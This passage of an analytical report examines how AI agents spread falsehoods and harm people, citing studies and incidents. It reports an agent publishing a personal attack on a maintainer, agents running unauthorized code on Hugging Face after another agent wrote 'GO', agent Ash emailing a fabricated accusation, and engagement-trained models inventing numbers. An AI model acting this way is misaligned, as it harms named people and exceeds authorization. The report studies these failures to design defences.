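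The operator also needs a plan for repairing harm. Rathbun's apology should have replaced the attack at the same address, so anyone following an old link would find the correction. The operator can keep a private copy of the original as evidence. Shambaugh himself asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record of the case.

### Who is to blame

The case against the operator is strong. They gave the agent a combative persona or let it develop one, connected it to a public website, discouraged it from asking questions and kept it running after the harm was obvious. They were also the only person who could stop it quickly. Jacobs accepted this kind of responsibility for TomWikiAssist, and Shambaugh wrote in his reply to Rathbun that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct.

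Rathbun disputed this in a comment that Shambaugh quotes, arguing that a boss who gives guidance only after an incident bears less responsibility than one who urges restraint beforehand. It also asked what an operator could do beyond adding a note to the prompt. But the boss who waits bears more responsibility, because failing to give guidance in time was part of the operator's negligence. Operators can also withdraw a credential, require approval or switch the agent off.

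A better objection is that the operator may not have foreseen an attack. The blogger Theahura, whom Shambaugh quotes, called the persona file "a very tame configuration", with nothing in it about being malicious. Many hobbyists will write something similar because they want an agent with character. If a few boastful lines can produce a personal attack, the companies that train models should make the models more resistant to such lines.

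Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked on their websites, but he does not describe testing this. One of his readers pointed out that a person would more likely ask for an emotional argument against discrimination, which a model might well write. Such wording should be less likely to mislead an agent's model, which in this case had the refusal, the maintainer's name and the command to publish in its context. But looking up a contributor, writing an opinion and updating a blog are each routine tasks, so a model that checks only one step at a time could miss that together they produce such a post.

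The two possibilities in Shambaugh's odds help show why neither safeguard is enough. If the agent acted alone, either a more careful operator or a more careful model could have prevented the attack. If the operator ordered it, approval steps would have been useless, because the same person would have approved the post. A refusal by the model might then have been the only barrier to publication. Shambaugh told Weiss that guardrails are needed at every level, from the AI laboratories to programs such as OpenClaw and the people who run them. He also noted that OpenClaw can use open models, so no company can impose safeguards on someone determined to avoid them.

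The operator should still answer to the person harmed, since only the operator can take down the post, correct it and stop the agent. Responsibility for the model's failure is harder to assign in this case. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and never said which model wrote the attack. An operator who records which model wrote each post could at least report the failure to the company that could fix it.

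## How falsehoods pass from agent to agent, and how to slow them

Another agent that looked up Scott Shambaugh could have found the invented details in MJ Rathbun's post, saved them and repeated them, with no sign that they came from a personal attack. Falsehoods can spread through a community this way even if every agent after the first means well.

### One false claim, step by step

A member of a gardening forum writes that cocoa-shell mulch is safe for dogs. This is false, because the shells contain theobromine, which is poisonous to dogs. An agent called Fern reads the post into its context, where nothing distinguishes it from a vet's advice. A dog owner then asks Fern for a list of safe mulches, and Fern includes cocoa shells.

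That evening Fern writes "cocoa mulch: dog-safe" in its memory. The note leaves out who made the claim and whether anyone checked it. When the subject comes up three weeks later, Fern answers from the note, in its own words and without citing a source.

A second agent, Moss, searches the forum and finds the original post and Fern's answer. It counts them as two sources that agree, although Fern's answer came from the post, and then adds its own answer. If Fern later looks for confirmation of its note, it will find Moss's answer. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses the term "false corroboration" for mistaking several records of one source for independent agreement. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces larger cascades to the same patterns: agents use each other's output as a premise, repetition adds social reinforcement, and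 agents store unverified claims in memory for reuse.

Copies in memory also make a claim harder to correct. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks a shopping assistant for low-carb frozen vegetables. The assistant's memory holds an old recommendation of keto bars, which may have been right at the time, along with restatements that the assistant saved each time it retrieved the original. These crowd out a later correction and change what the assistant chooses.

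The wording of a claim also changes as agents pass it on. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims along a chain of five agents, each of which had to write a "verified" summary for the next. Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted the claims, and the agents could not check them. When all five agents used the same model, 75% of the claims kept their meaning after the first agent and 63% after the fifth. Unsupported additions rose from 21% of the statements in the text to 31%. Fern's note might likewise pick up an unsupported claim that vets recommend the mulch.

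### When a claim keeps spreading

The reproduction number, which predicts whether an exchange of messages grows, also applies to a claim. Suppose 20 agents read each post containing the claim, 30% of them accept it, and a quarter of those repeat it in their own posts. Each post then leads to 20 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 1.5 further posts. If the claim starts in one post, the tenth round alone would add about 58 posts on average.

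A check that stops half the repeats lowers the average number of repeats per post from 1.5 to 0.75. The claim then dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, including the first. A check that stopped only a third of the repeats would lower the average to 1.

Stopping agents from repeating a false claim does not correct the agents that have already accepted it. If four posts have 20 readers each and 30% of those readers accept the claim, about 24 agents will have a false note in memory, or fewer if some agents read more than one post. If a designer instead halved the share of readers who accept the claim, the number of posts would be the same but only about 12 agents would hold the falsehood. The reproduction number alone therefore understates the value of measures that act early in the sequence.

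*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines a similar number for claims a model made up. Both versions assume that readers judge independently and that each gets one chance to repeat what it read. Agents often violate both assumptions.

### Why agreement among agents is weak evidence

When a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each agent judges such claims correctly 80% of the time, one agent's approval makes the odds 4 to 1 that the claim is true. If three agents approve and their errors are independent, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the three always make the same mistakes, the second and third approvals add no evidence, and the probability stays at 80%.

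Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. More accurate models were more likely to share their errors, so newer models will not necessarily be more independent.

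Forecasts show the same pattern. Across 568 questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them is as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Averaging forecasts from twenty models with r = 0.77 is therefore as good as averaging about 1.3 independent forecasts, compared with about 4.2 for twenty people with r = 0.2.

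Asking one model many times helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that a model's repeated answers to a question vary at random around its typical error on that question. Averaging the answers removes the random variation but leaves the typical error. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

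A vote among several models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that got it right.

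Some of this correlation comes from the tests, since a badly worded question misleads every model. Agreement still has some value, particularly between agents that have read different original documents. But agents in a live community may share a method as well as a model. In the laboratory study of OpenClaw agents, Shapira and colleagues describe an email sent to Doug and Mira, two agents that both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The sender claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over his email and Discord accounts. Both agents rejected the email after checking with Andy's Discord account, which the email had said was stolen, and one called the other's matching conclusion "good redundancy". They were right, but if the account had really been stolen, both would have been wrong for the same reason.

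### What shared models and memory do to the number

If 20 readers judge independently, about six accept each post. If all 20 run on the same model, they may all accept a claim or all reject it. Suppose the model accepts 30% of false claims. The reproduction number is then 20 × 0.25 = 5 for those claims and 0 for the other 70%. The average is still 1.5, and a check that stops half the repeats lowers it to 0.75. An operator who measured only the average would think the check had worked, but the claims the model accepts would have a reproduction number of 2.5 and keep spreading.

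An agent that remembers a claim can repeat it whenever the subject comes up, which on a gardening forum may be every spring. With the check in place, an agent that accepted the mulch claim repeats it with probability 0.125 each time. Six such agents produce 0.75 further posts on average the first time the subject comes up. If it comes up twice, they produce 1.5 in total, and the claim spreads again.

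Other departures from the model can speed or slow the spread. Agents that see a claim again may take the repetition as confirmation, and an agent that earns votes for surprising posts may repeat more of them. But readers overlap, so a claim eventually runs out of new agents to reach. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found in simulated attacks that a few agents do most of the spreading, which is a reason to check widely read agents more strictly. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the reproduction number as a quantity to estimate separately for each deployment, because repeated contact and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold.

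### Experiments with planted falsehoods

Early work focused on deliberate attacks. In 2024, Ju and colleagues studied how an attacker could manipulate agents into spreading false or toxic information, which could then persist in documents that agents retrieved. Experiments from 2026 use newer models and follow a falsehood for longer, including after its source is gone.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 540 invented false claims spread among agents. Each claim assigned a made-up thing to a category. One agent promoted a claim to five honest agents for ten rounds. In every round, the agents searched a small simulated web, exchanged messages, updated their private memories, and published articles if they accepted the claim. When asked about the claims in isolation, none of the ten models tested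 accepted more than 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, the share of honest agents that accepted the claim ranged from 34% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for Qwen3-32B, depending on the model and the network. GPT-5.5 averaged about 50%.

The agents mostly accepted or rejected a claim together. In the fully connected network, 34.0% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents accepted the claim they were given, and all five accepted the same claim in 32.5% of cases. If each agent had decided independently with a 34% chance of accepting, all five would have accepted about 0.5% of the claims. They may have agreed because they shared a model, read the same articles, or talked to each other.

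Yu and colleagues compared a network in which everyone could message everyone, a branching tree, and two communities with few links between them. For most models, final acceptance of claims was similar in all three, but for Claude Opus 5 it fell from 47% in the fully connected network to 34% in the two communities. Among the Qwen models, the last agents to accept a claim did so sooner in the two communities, after 3.7 rounds on average instead of 5.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbours received more conflicting messages, which delayed acceptance.

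The shared web probably explains why the network's shape mattered so little. An agent with no direct link to the promoter could still find its articles by searching. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing. A single source can therefore keep reaching new readers through search until the falsehood has reached everyone, even if its reproduction number is below 1. A designer who restricts which agents may message each other also has to consider what they can all look up.

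These acceptance rates should be read with caution, because the simulated web contained no evidence against the claims. An agent that reads three articles about a new product, and none denying that it exists, can reasonably accept that the product is real. But the Qwen models also accepted 82% of the claims that Yu and colleagues designed to be impossible, and 72% of those about mathematics.

A group of agents can miss the truth even when its members have enough evidence between them to find it. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial views of a story in which characters move an object several times. Together, the agents had seen enough to work out where the object ended up. When all five were honest, a majority answered correctly in 72.5% of runs. When one of the two agents that saw the last move lied about it, a majority of the other four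 answered correctly in 14.2% of runs.

The second witness still told the truth in those runs, and the other agents read its testimony. By the final round of discussion, 70.7% of the remaining agents' statements endorsed the liar's account and 25.4% endorsed the honest witness's. More discussion made matters worse by turning uncertainty into agreement on the wrong answer.

Removing the source did not help much in either experiment. In a version of the turnip test with GPT-5.5, the key witness testified and left before the discussion. When it left without saying anything useful, the others found the truth in 93 of 120 runs. When it lied first, they found the truth in about 37. Yu and colleagues silenced their promoter after the fifth round but left its articles online. In tests with two small models, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds. Banning an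 account that spreads falsehoods is still sensible, but its articles and other agents' memories of what it said remain.

Among well-meant agents, honest error is a more likely problem than deception. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on groups of three agents, none meant to deceive, in which some members were given a false passage. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a vote among three agents that had not talked. On moral questions it was worse, because the misinformed agent persuaded others when it would otherwise have been outvoted. With two or three misinformed agents, debate often recovered some of the lost accuracy.

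The misinformed agent disagreed more often than the other agents, but it was no more persuasive than they were when they disagreed. Other agents adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. An operator who lets agents settle a question by discussion should vary which agent speaks last.

### How readily agents take bad advice

During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorization. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and ran unauthorized code.

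*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) recounts this case and tests how well agents resist such influence, an ability the paper calls vigilance. Six models had to find a safe download among malicious websites, choose a genuine bargain among online listings, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. An adviser that knew the right answer either helped or misled them. The agents succeeded about 71% of the time on their own, 91% with helpful advice, and about 31% with misleading advice.

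The models could tell good advice from bad when asked to. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each recommended action from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal), and the ratings averaged −0.47 for bad advice and 0.54 for good. The agents failed because they followed the advice without assessing it in this way.

Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness" that makes an agent assess advice before acting on it. One call to the model extracts the action the adviser recommends, a second rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The program keeps a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5 and rises or falls with each rating. When the recommended action differs from the one chosen without advice, the agent takes the advice only if the trust score exceeds an estimate of the agent's own ability.

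With bad advice, the harness raised the success rate by 36 points, and a one-sentence warning that the advice might be manipulative raised it by 18. But the harness also removed 17 of the 20 points that good advice had added, and the warning removed about 16. Agents with the harness scored roughly 67% with bad advice and 74% with good advice, compared with 71% without an adviser. The harness mostly makes the agent ignore the adviser, although the paper describes it as keeping the benefit of good advice.

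The harness's trust formula helps explain this. The first piece of good advice, rated v, raises trust from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.25v². At the average rating of 0.54, trust reaches only 0.57, so an agent whose ability is about 0.7 will keep its own choice. Two of the three tasks involve just one decision. An adviser with a long record could earn more trust, but the experiment did not test that, and it used only 24 different tasks.

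In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable did much less harm. When all three agents had read a false passage and then voted, the warning recovered up to 18 points of accuracy, with no significant loss when the passage was true. The difference may be that the models in Becker's experiments could often answer the questions from general knowledge, whereas the adviser knew things the agents could not easily work out. An agent on a forum faces both situations. It can answer many questions before reading the thread and compare its answer with what others wrote, but it has to rely on members to learn what happened at last week's meeting.

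### The accusation that Ash sent out

In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash spread a false accusation invented to test it. On 19 February 2026, the researcher Natalie posed as Ash's owner, Chris. She told Ash that Haman Harasha was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and instructed it to warn everyone it could and to ask other agents to write about him on Moltbook. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", after the villain of the biblical Book of Esther.

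Ash emailed its entire contact list and others. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, recipients of the email were asking Natalie about it.

Shapira and colleagues list this as libel within the agents' community, but they don't report that any other agent accepted the accusation or passed it on. The case therefore shows how easily Ash accepted and repeated a falsehood, but it doesn't provide an estimate of a reproduction number. The people who received the message questioned it, but Ash had not. Ash had only the word of someone whose identity it had not verified, and a claim of an emergency discouraged it from waiting.

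Useful warnings also pass from agent to agent. When Natalie asked Doug and Mira to move a file and list the contents of their directories, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later listed the requests for Mira and described them as a pattern of social engineering, meaning manipulation to gain access. Mira agreed to stop complying. It had received the same requests, so it could check Doug's description against its own experience. A rule against passing on any warning would have blocked this one. A better rule would allow warnings the recipient can check, and require agents to send accusations against a named person to the operator first.

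### Defences at each step

| Defence | Step it acts on | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording where a claim came from | Storing, counting | A record to keep with every claim | The agent loses the record, or the original source is wrong |
| Checking before repeating | Repeating | A search and an extra model call | The search finds copies of the falsehood |
| Marking stored claims as unverified | Storing, later use | True claims are also harder to use | Nothing enforces the mark |
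| Mixing models | Accepting, counting | Running and testing several models | The models share the error |
| Sending corrections along the claim's path | All later steps | A log of where each claim went | Silent readers miss it, and attackers can fake it |

A claim's provenance is a record of where it came from. In the chains of agents that Cao and Dou built, adding the claim's source, evidence, support status and history kept its meaning intact in 97% of cases after five agents, up from 63% without them. This helps agents copy a claim faithfully but doesn't make it more accurate. A false claim would also arrive unchanged, although the next agent could at least see that nobody had supported it.

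Models do not reliably preserve such records. At each step, between 84% and 94% of outputs in the same-model chains preserved the full record. If failures were independent, only about 60% of records would survive all five steps intact. The program, rather than the model, should therefore copy the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each memory's source, time, later changes and any conflicts or withdrawals, and notes that such record-keeping is still underdeveloped.

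Provenance also allows a more accurate count of independent sources. *Stored Is Not Supported* defines two claims as independent only if each goes back to at least one recognised original source and they have no sources in common. Fern and Moss would count as one source because both go back to the same forum post.

Requiring independent sources can also keep out most true claims, however. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for deciding which claims could enter a memory shared by six agents. Rules that required two independent sources admitted 12% to 31% of false claims, but only 5% to 13% of true ones. Many true claims have just one source when they first appear. A rule that admitted only claims labelled as coming from an authoritative source did better, admitting 12% to 16% of false claims and 13%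 to 48% of true ones, but it depends on the labels being accurate. Keeping falsehoods out is still worthwhile, because once a false claim was in the shared memory and nothing there contradicted it, an agent that relied on this memory repeated it at least 97% of the time.

Checking before repeating avoids some of this loss because the agent can still use a claim privately while it looks for support. The agent has to check an original document, such as a poison-control page on cocoa shells, because a search of the forum would find Fern's and Moss's posts. It also has to check early. In Becker and colleagues' debates, a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, because the agents had already stated their answers. Yan and colleagues added three observers with no evidence of their own to the turnip discussions. When the observers took part, they cut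 wrong majorities by 90%, but they also reduced right ones, so the group ended up uncertain more often. When the question is about a dangerous dose of medicine, it is much better for the group to be uncertain than confidently wrong.

A mark such as "unverified" works only if a program acts on it. Yu and colleagues labelled trustworthy pages on their simulated web as official, and acceptance barely changed, from 84.4% to 83.4%. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), three agents shared a memory that contained a withdrawn policy. By default, an average of 1.3 agents took an unsafe action based on it. When a program filtered out withdrawn items every time an agent read the memory, none did in 810 trials. A program could block unverified claims from public posts but leave them available for private notes, since filtering them out entirely would be too drastic for most agents.

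A saved link needs the same care, because the page it points to can change. A researcher persuaded Ash to save a link to a "constitution" that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added harmful instructions, and Ash shared the link with another agent without being asked. A dated copy of the page would have preserved the version Ash agreed to.

Mixing models is the weakest of these defences. Apart from the shared errors, Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it approves wrong answers it would have given itself. A mixed group can also distort claims more than a group running one model. When Cao and Dou used a different model at each step, only 31% of claims kept their meaning after five agents. The share fell most at the fourth step, from 79% to 42%, so one poor summariser may have caused much of the loss. A second model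 is more useful for checking a claim against an original source than for giving another opinion.

Corrections can lead agents to reject a falsehood they have already accepted. Yu and colleagues tried two kinds after silencing the promoter, apparently with Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models. Publishing articles that refuted the claim reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 57.1%, and sending a correction directly to every honest agent reduced it to 27.8%. A general reminder to think independently, given from the start, reduced it only to 79.7%.

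An agent can keep a log of what it repeated and where, so that it knows which posts to correct and whom to notify. When Fern learns that cocoa mulch is poisonous, it can edit its old answers, reply once in threads that it can't edit, and notify Moss, whose answer cited Fern's. Moss should then do the same. This would take fewer messages than contacting every agent, which would create a flood of unwanted contact. But no experiment has tested this method, and agents that read the thread without replying would still have the false note, because nobody has a complete list of readers on an open forum. The correction should link to an original source, because an agent that accepted every message labelled "correction" would be easy to deceive. The correction should also mark the old note and all its copies as withdrawn, or they may crowd it out later.

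### Swarms that fake a consensus

Hostile operators can exploit agents that trust majorities. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned about groups of AI-controlled accounts that coordinate towards a shared goal with little human oversight. The accounts keep their identities and memories over time, vary their tone and adapt to people's reactions. They can repeat a message in many communities and like each other's posts until the message appears to have broad, independent support. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus.

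They are concerned with the effect on human publics, but the problem applies at least as much to an agent that counts opinions. An honest account's agreement is evidence because the account might have disagreed if the claim were false. If agents are right 80% of the time, ten independent approvals would give odds of more than a million to one that the claim is true. If one operator controls all ten accounts, the accounts would approve the claim whether or not it was true, so their approval should not change the odds at all. If an agent follows the majority in a thread with 30 honest participants, 31 false accounts can change its view.

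Filters that merge near-identical messages fail when the messages vary in tone. Asking for an original source is a stronger defence, because a claim repeated by a thousand accounts that cite nothing still has no source. But a hostile operator can also manufacture sources. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that language models will absorb them in training. The operator of a well-meant agent therefore has to decide which original sources to accept, and any list of accepted sources will leave out some honest witnesses.

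It is unclear how common such swarms are. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) found no clear evidence by October that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Having many accounts also doesn't guarantee influence. In Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, run by people rather than agents, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Agents may be easier to influence than people. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, one promoter brought acceptance to 84.4% in the small Qwen model, and five raised it only to 88.5%.

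Platforms can look for coordination instead of judging posts one at a time. *The next generation of disinformation* (2026), a summary from the German science news service idw, lists the main proposals from the *Science* article: detecting statistically unlikely coordination, offering verification that protects privacy, and sharing evidence through an "AI Influence Observatory". Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to imitate genuine grassroots movements in response, which are already hard to tell apart from coordinated campaigns. Honest agents could also set off these detectors, since many use the same few models, run on the same half-hourly schedule and make the same mistakes. A platform could clear them more easily if each had a verified link to a separate operator.

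## What agents learn when they are rewarded for attention

Agents can start spreading falsehoods without anyone deceiving them if likes, votes or replies determine which posts they imitate. Readers like posts for many reasons besides accuracy, so the agents will imitate popular posts whether or not they are true.

Suppose the agents on a gardening forum copy earlier posts in proportion to the likes each one received. Exaggerated posts ("this mulch doubles your harvest") get 55 likes on average, and accurate ones get 45. Each round of copying then multiplies the ratio of exaggerated to accurate posts by 55/45, or about 1.22. If 1% of posts are exaggerated at the start, most will be after 23 rounds, even though no agent set out to exaggerate and readers only slightly preferred the exaggerated posts.

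Engagement (likes, replies, shares and follows) can have this effect through training, memory or ranking. Training on engagement changes the model itself, and so everything it writes afterwards. An agent can note in its memory that a post did well and write more like it, but its operator can read and delete the note. With ranking, the platform shows popular posts to more readers, which changes what people see even if every agent writes as before.

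### Training a model to win likes

For *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win sales, votes or likes. The title is their term for achieving competitive success by sacrificing honesty or safety.

In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. Its instructions were to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". Twenty simulated users, each with a short biography and all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then commented on the posts and chose one to like. One example biography is of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

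El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the post that most users preferred and the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to produce similar posts and reasoning. Text feedback added a second task, predicting what each user would say about the posts, so that the model could learn why users preferred one. They used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

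In the tests, each trained model competed against its untrained version. GPT-4o also checked every post for numbers that were not in the article. El and Zou count such numbers as disinformation. In one case, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the post gave the number as 80. El and Zou repeated the experiment with users described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

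| Model and training | Wins, users with biographies | Posts with invented numbers | Wins, users with demographics only | Posts with invented numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | – | 2.70% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 52.4% | 2.38% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 55.7% | 4.79% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | – | 5.86% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 55.1% | 4.39% |
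| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 55.8% | 5.66% |

The paper's best-known result, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, comes from Qwen with text feedback and the first audience. The gain means the trained model won 57.5% of contests instead of the 50% expected by chance. Posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. The paper also reports 16.3% more posts encouraging harmful behaviour, or only about three extra posts in 1,024.

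Every model became more popular after training, but in five of the eight comparisons it also invented fewer numbers. After training with text feedback, both models invented numbers at a rate of roughly 5% with either audience, although Qwen had started well below that rate and Llama above it. Training may pull a model towards whatever style its audience likes, which would lead a careful model to invent more numbers and a careless one to invent fewer, but four results are too few to be sure.

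The headline figures for elections are less reliable. The paper's summary pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. With the demographic audience, election disinformation did not rise on average.

The check for invented numbers would also miss a post that blamed the wrong person for the bombing. The simulated users had little reason to penalise made-up claims, since their instructions were only to pick a post they would like while scrolling through a feed. El and Zou acknowledge that real people may know the facts and penalise fabrication.

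Real people judged only the sales pitches. They preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), so it appealed to real people as well as simulated customers. The study did not test whether people would also reward false social media posts.

The experiment shows that telling a model to be truthful may not be enough. Qwen had that instruction throughout and still invented more numbers after three of the four runs that trained it to win likes.

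### Votes and memory on Moltbook

An agent can also respond to votes without retraining. It might write in its memory file, "The post about consciousness got 400 upvotes, so write more like it," and read that line before every later post.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, looked for signs of this in the first month of activity by about 148,000 agents on Moltbook. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma (the site's running total of approval) and fell to about 35% for those with around 5 karma. They concluded that rewards make agents post more.

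Chance explains part of this pattern. If an agent's top post is equally likely to be any of its n posts, the average share of its posts that come after the top one is (n − 1)/(2n). That is 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten, so 35% is normal for an agent that posts rarely and ignores votes. The 60% is higher than chance would produce, but top posts could also have come early because votes were easiest to win in the site's first days.

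Feng and colleagues also compared posts with the agents' descriptions of themselves. Of 9,214 agents, 71.0% wrote posts that matched their description less closely after their top post than before it. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, on a scale where 1 is identical meaning.

This comparison has no control group, and Moltbook was changing quickly. Posts for a token-trading scheme made up 57.2% of the month's posts and 96.0% of those on 9 February. Unless the comparison excludes these posts, an agent that joined the scheme after its most popular post would appear to have changed because of votes. Splitting each agent's history at a random post would show how much its posts change regardless of votes.

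Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a better-controlled test. They divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten and identified the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each block. If an agent learns from votes, its posts in the next block should move closer to the high-scoring ones and away from the low-scoring ones. As a control, they repeated the calculation with randomly shuffled scores. The real and shuffled results were almost identical and centred on zero, for both meaning and wording.

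Both studies can be right, because votes may affect how much an agent posts without affecting what it writes about. An agent can also move away from its self-description without moving towards whatever won votes. The samples differ too, since the test with shuffled scores needs at least twenty posts per agent, while the average agent in the MoltNet data made seven. Li and colleagues found that the most active agents changed least.

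The shuffled test deserves more weight on whether votes change content. It may still miss a loss of accuracy, because a post can go from "this mulch may help" to "this mulch doubles your harvest" without changing subject. It also doesn't show that agents can't learn from votes. To do so, an agent has to look up its scores and save a note about them, and many agents on Moltbook may never have done this.

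Agents may respond faster when the reward is more direct. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports that tokens spread through thousands of posts during the study, which the researchers took as a sign of rapid coordination. However, operators who wanted tokens could have told their agents to write those posts.

Replies would be an especially poor reward on Moltbook. According to The Decoder, the security company Zenity Labs found that the half-hourly heartbeat made agents reread and comment on the same posts, so a high reply count may result more from the schedule than from the post itself.

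### Ranking by popularity

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested the effects of ranking on a simulated platform with 500 users. GPT-4o-mini played each user, using a profile based on an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. A user's timeline held five posts from accounts they followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

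The users soon separated by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this separation as (E − I)/(E + I), where E is the number of follow links between political groups and I the number within them. It averaged −0.84, meaning 92% of links stayed within a group. Attention was very unequal, with 10% of posts receiving 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11 and was almost zero in one of the five runs.

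They then tried six changes that other researchers had proposed:

| Change | What improved | What did not improve or got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first for posts from strangers | The top account's followers fell from 203 to 56 | Partisan users gained influence, and the parties stayed apart |
| Less visibility for popular posts | The top account's followers fell to 132 | No effect on party separation or partisan influence |
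| More posts from the other party | Almost nothing | Users still engaged mainly with their own side |
| Priority for empathetic, well-reasoned posts | Links between groups rose from 8% to 13%, and partisan users had less advantage | Attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hidden repost and follower counts | Almost nothing | Users reposted and followed more |
| Hidden biographies | Almost nothing | Attention became slightly more concentrated |

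Showing the newest posts first reduced inequality because popular posts no longer gained extra visibility. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may have stood out more in such a feed, which would explain why partisan users gained influence.

The paper argues that the underlying problem is how networks grow. Users discover new accounts through reposts, follow some of them, and then see more of what those accounts share. The paper also claims that the problems appear even without a recommendation algorithm, but the original platform filled half of every timeline with popular posts. The chronological version is better evidence for this claim, since the parties stayed apart there too. The simulation didn't measure accuracy in any version, so it doesn't show whether ranking by popularity spreads more falsehoods.

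### Whether simulated users behave like people

A language model playing a Republican or a Democrat may act like a stereotype. If it follows members of its own party more readily than a real voter would, the simulation will exaggerate how far the parties separate and underestimate what a reform could achieve.

Larooij and Törnberg reply that they built a minimal model to identify mechanisms, not a realistic copy of a platform. They got the same broad patterns with Llama and DeepSeek models. They present their findings as a starting point rather than as definitive. *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) quotes an Ars Technica interview in which Törnberg acknowledged biases and limitations but said the method captured human behaviour "in a more plausible way".

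The reply justifies using the simulation to find ideas worth testing. Repeating the simulation with other models provides weaker support, because language models often share errors and may share stereotypes. Small design decisions could also affect the results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to check whether their results hold when details such as feed size and memory change. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) adds the format of the personas to those details.

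Chronological feeds had a different effect in a model based on real behaviour. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a mathematical model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. When they simulated a chronological feed for everyone, users spread their attention over more accounts and audiences became less segregated in every month, while engagement fell modestly.

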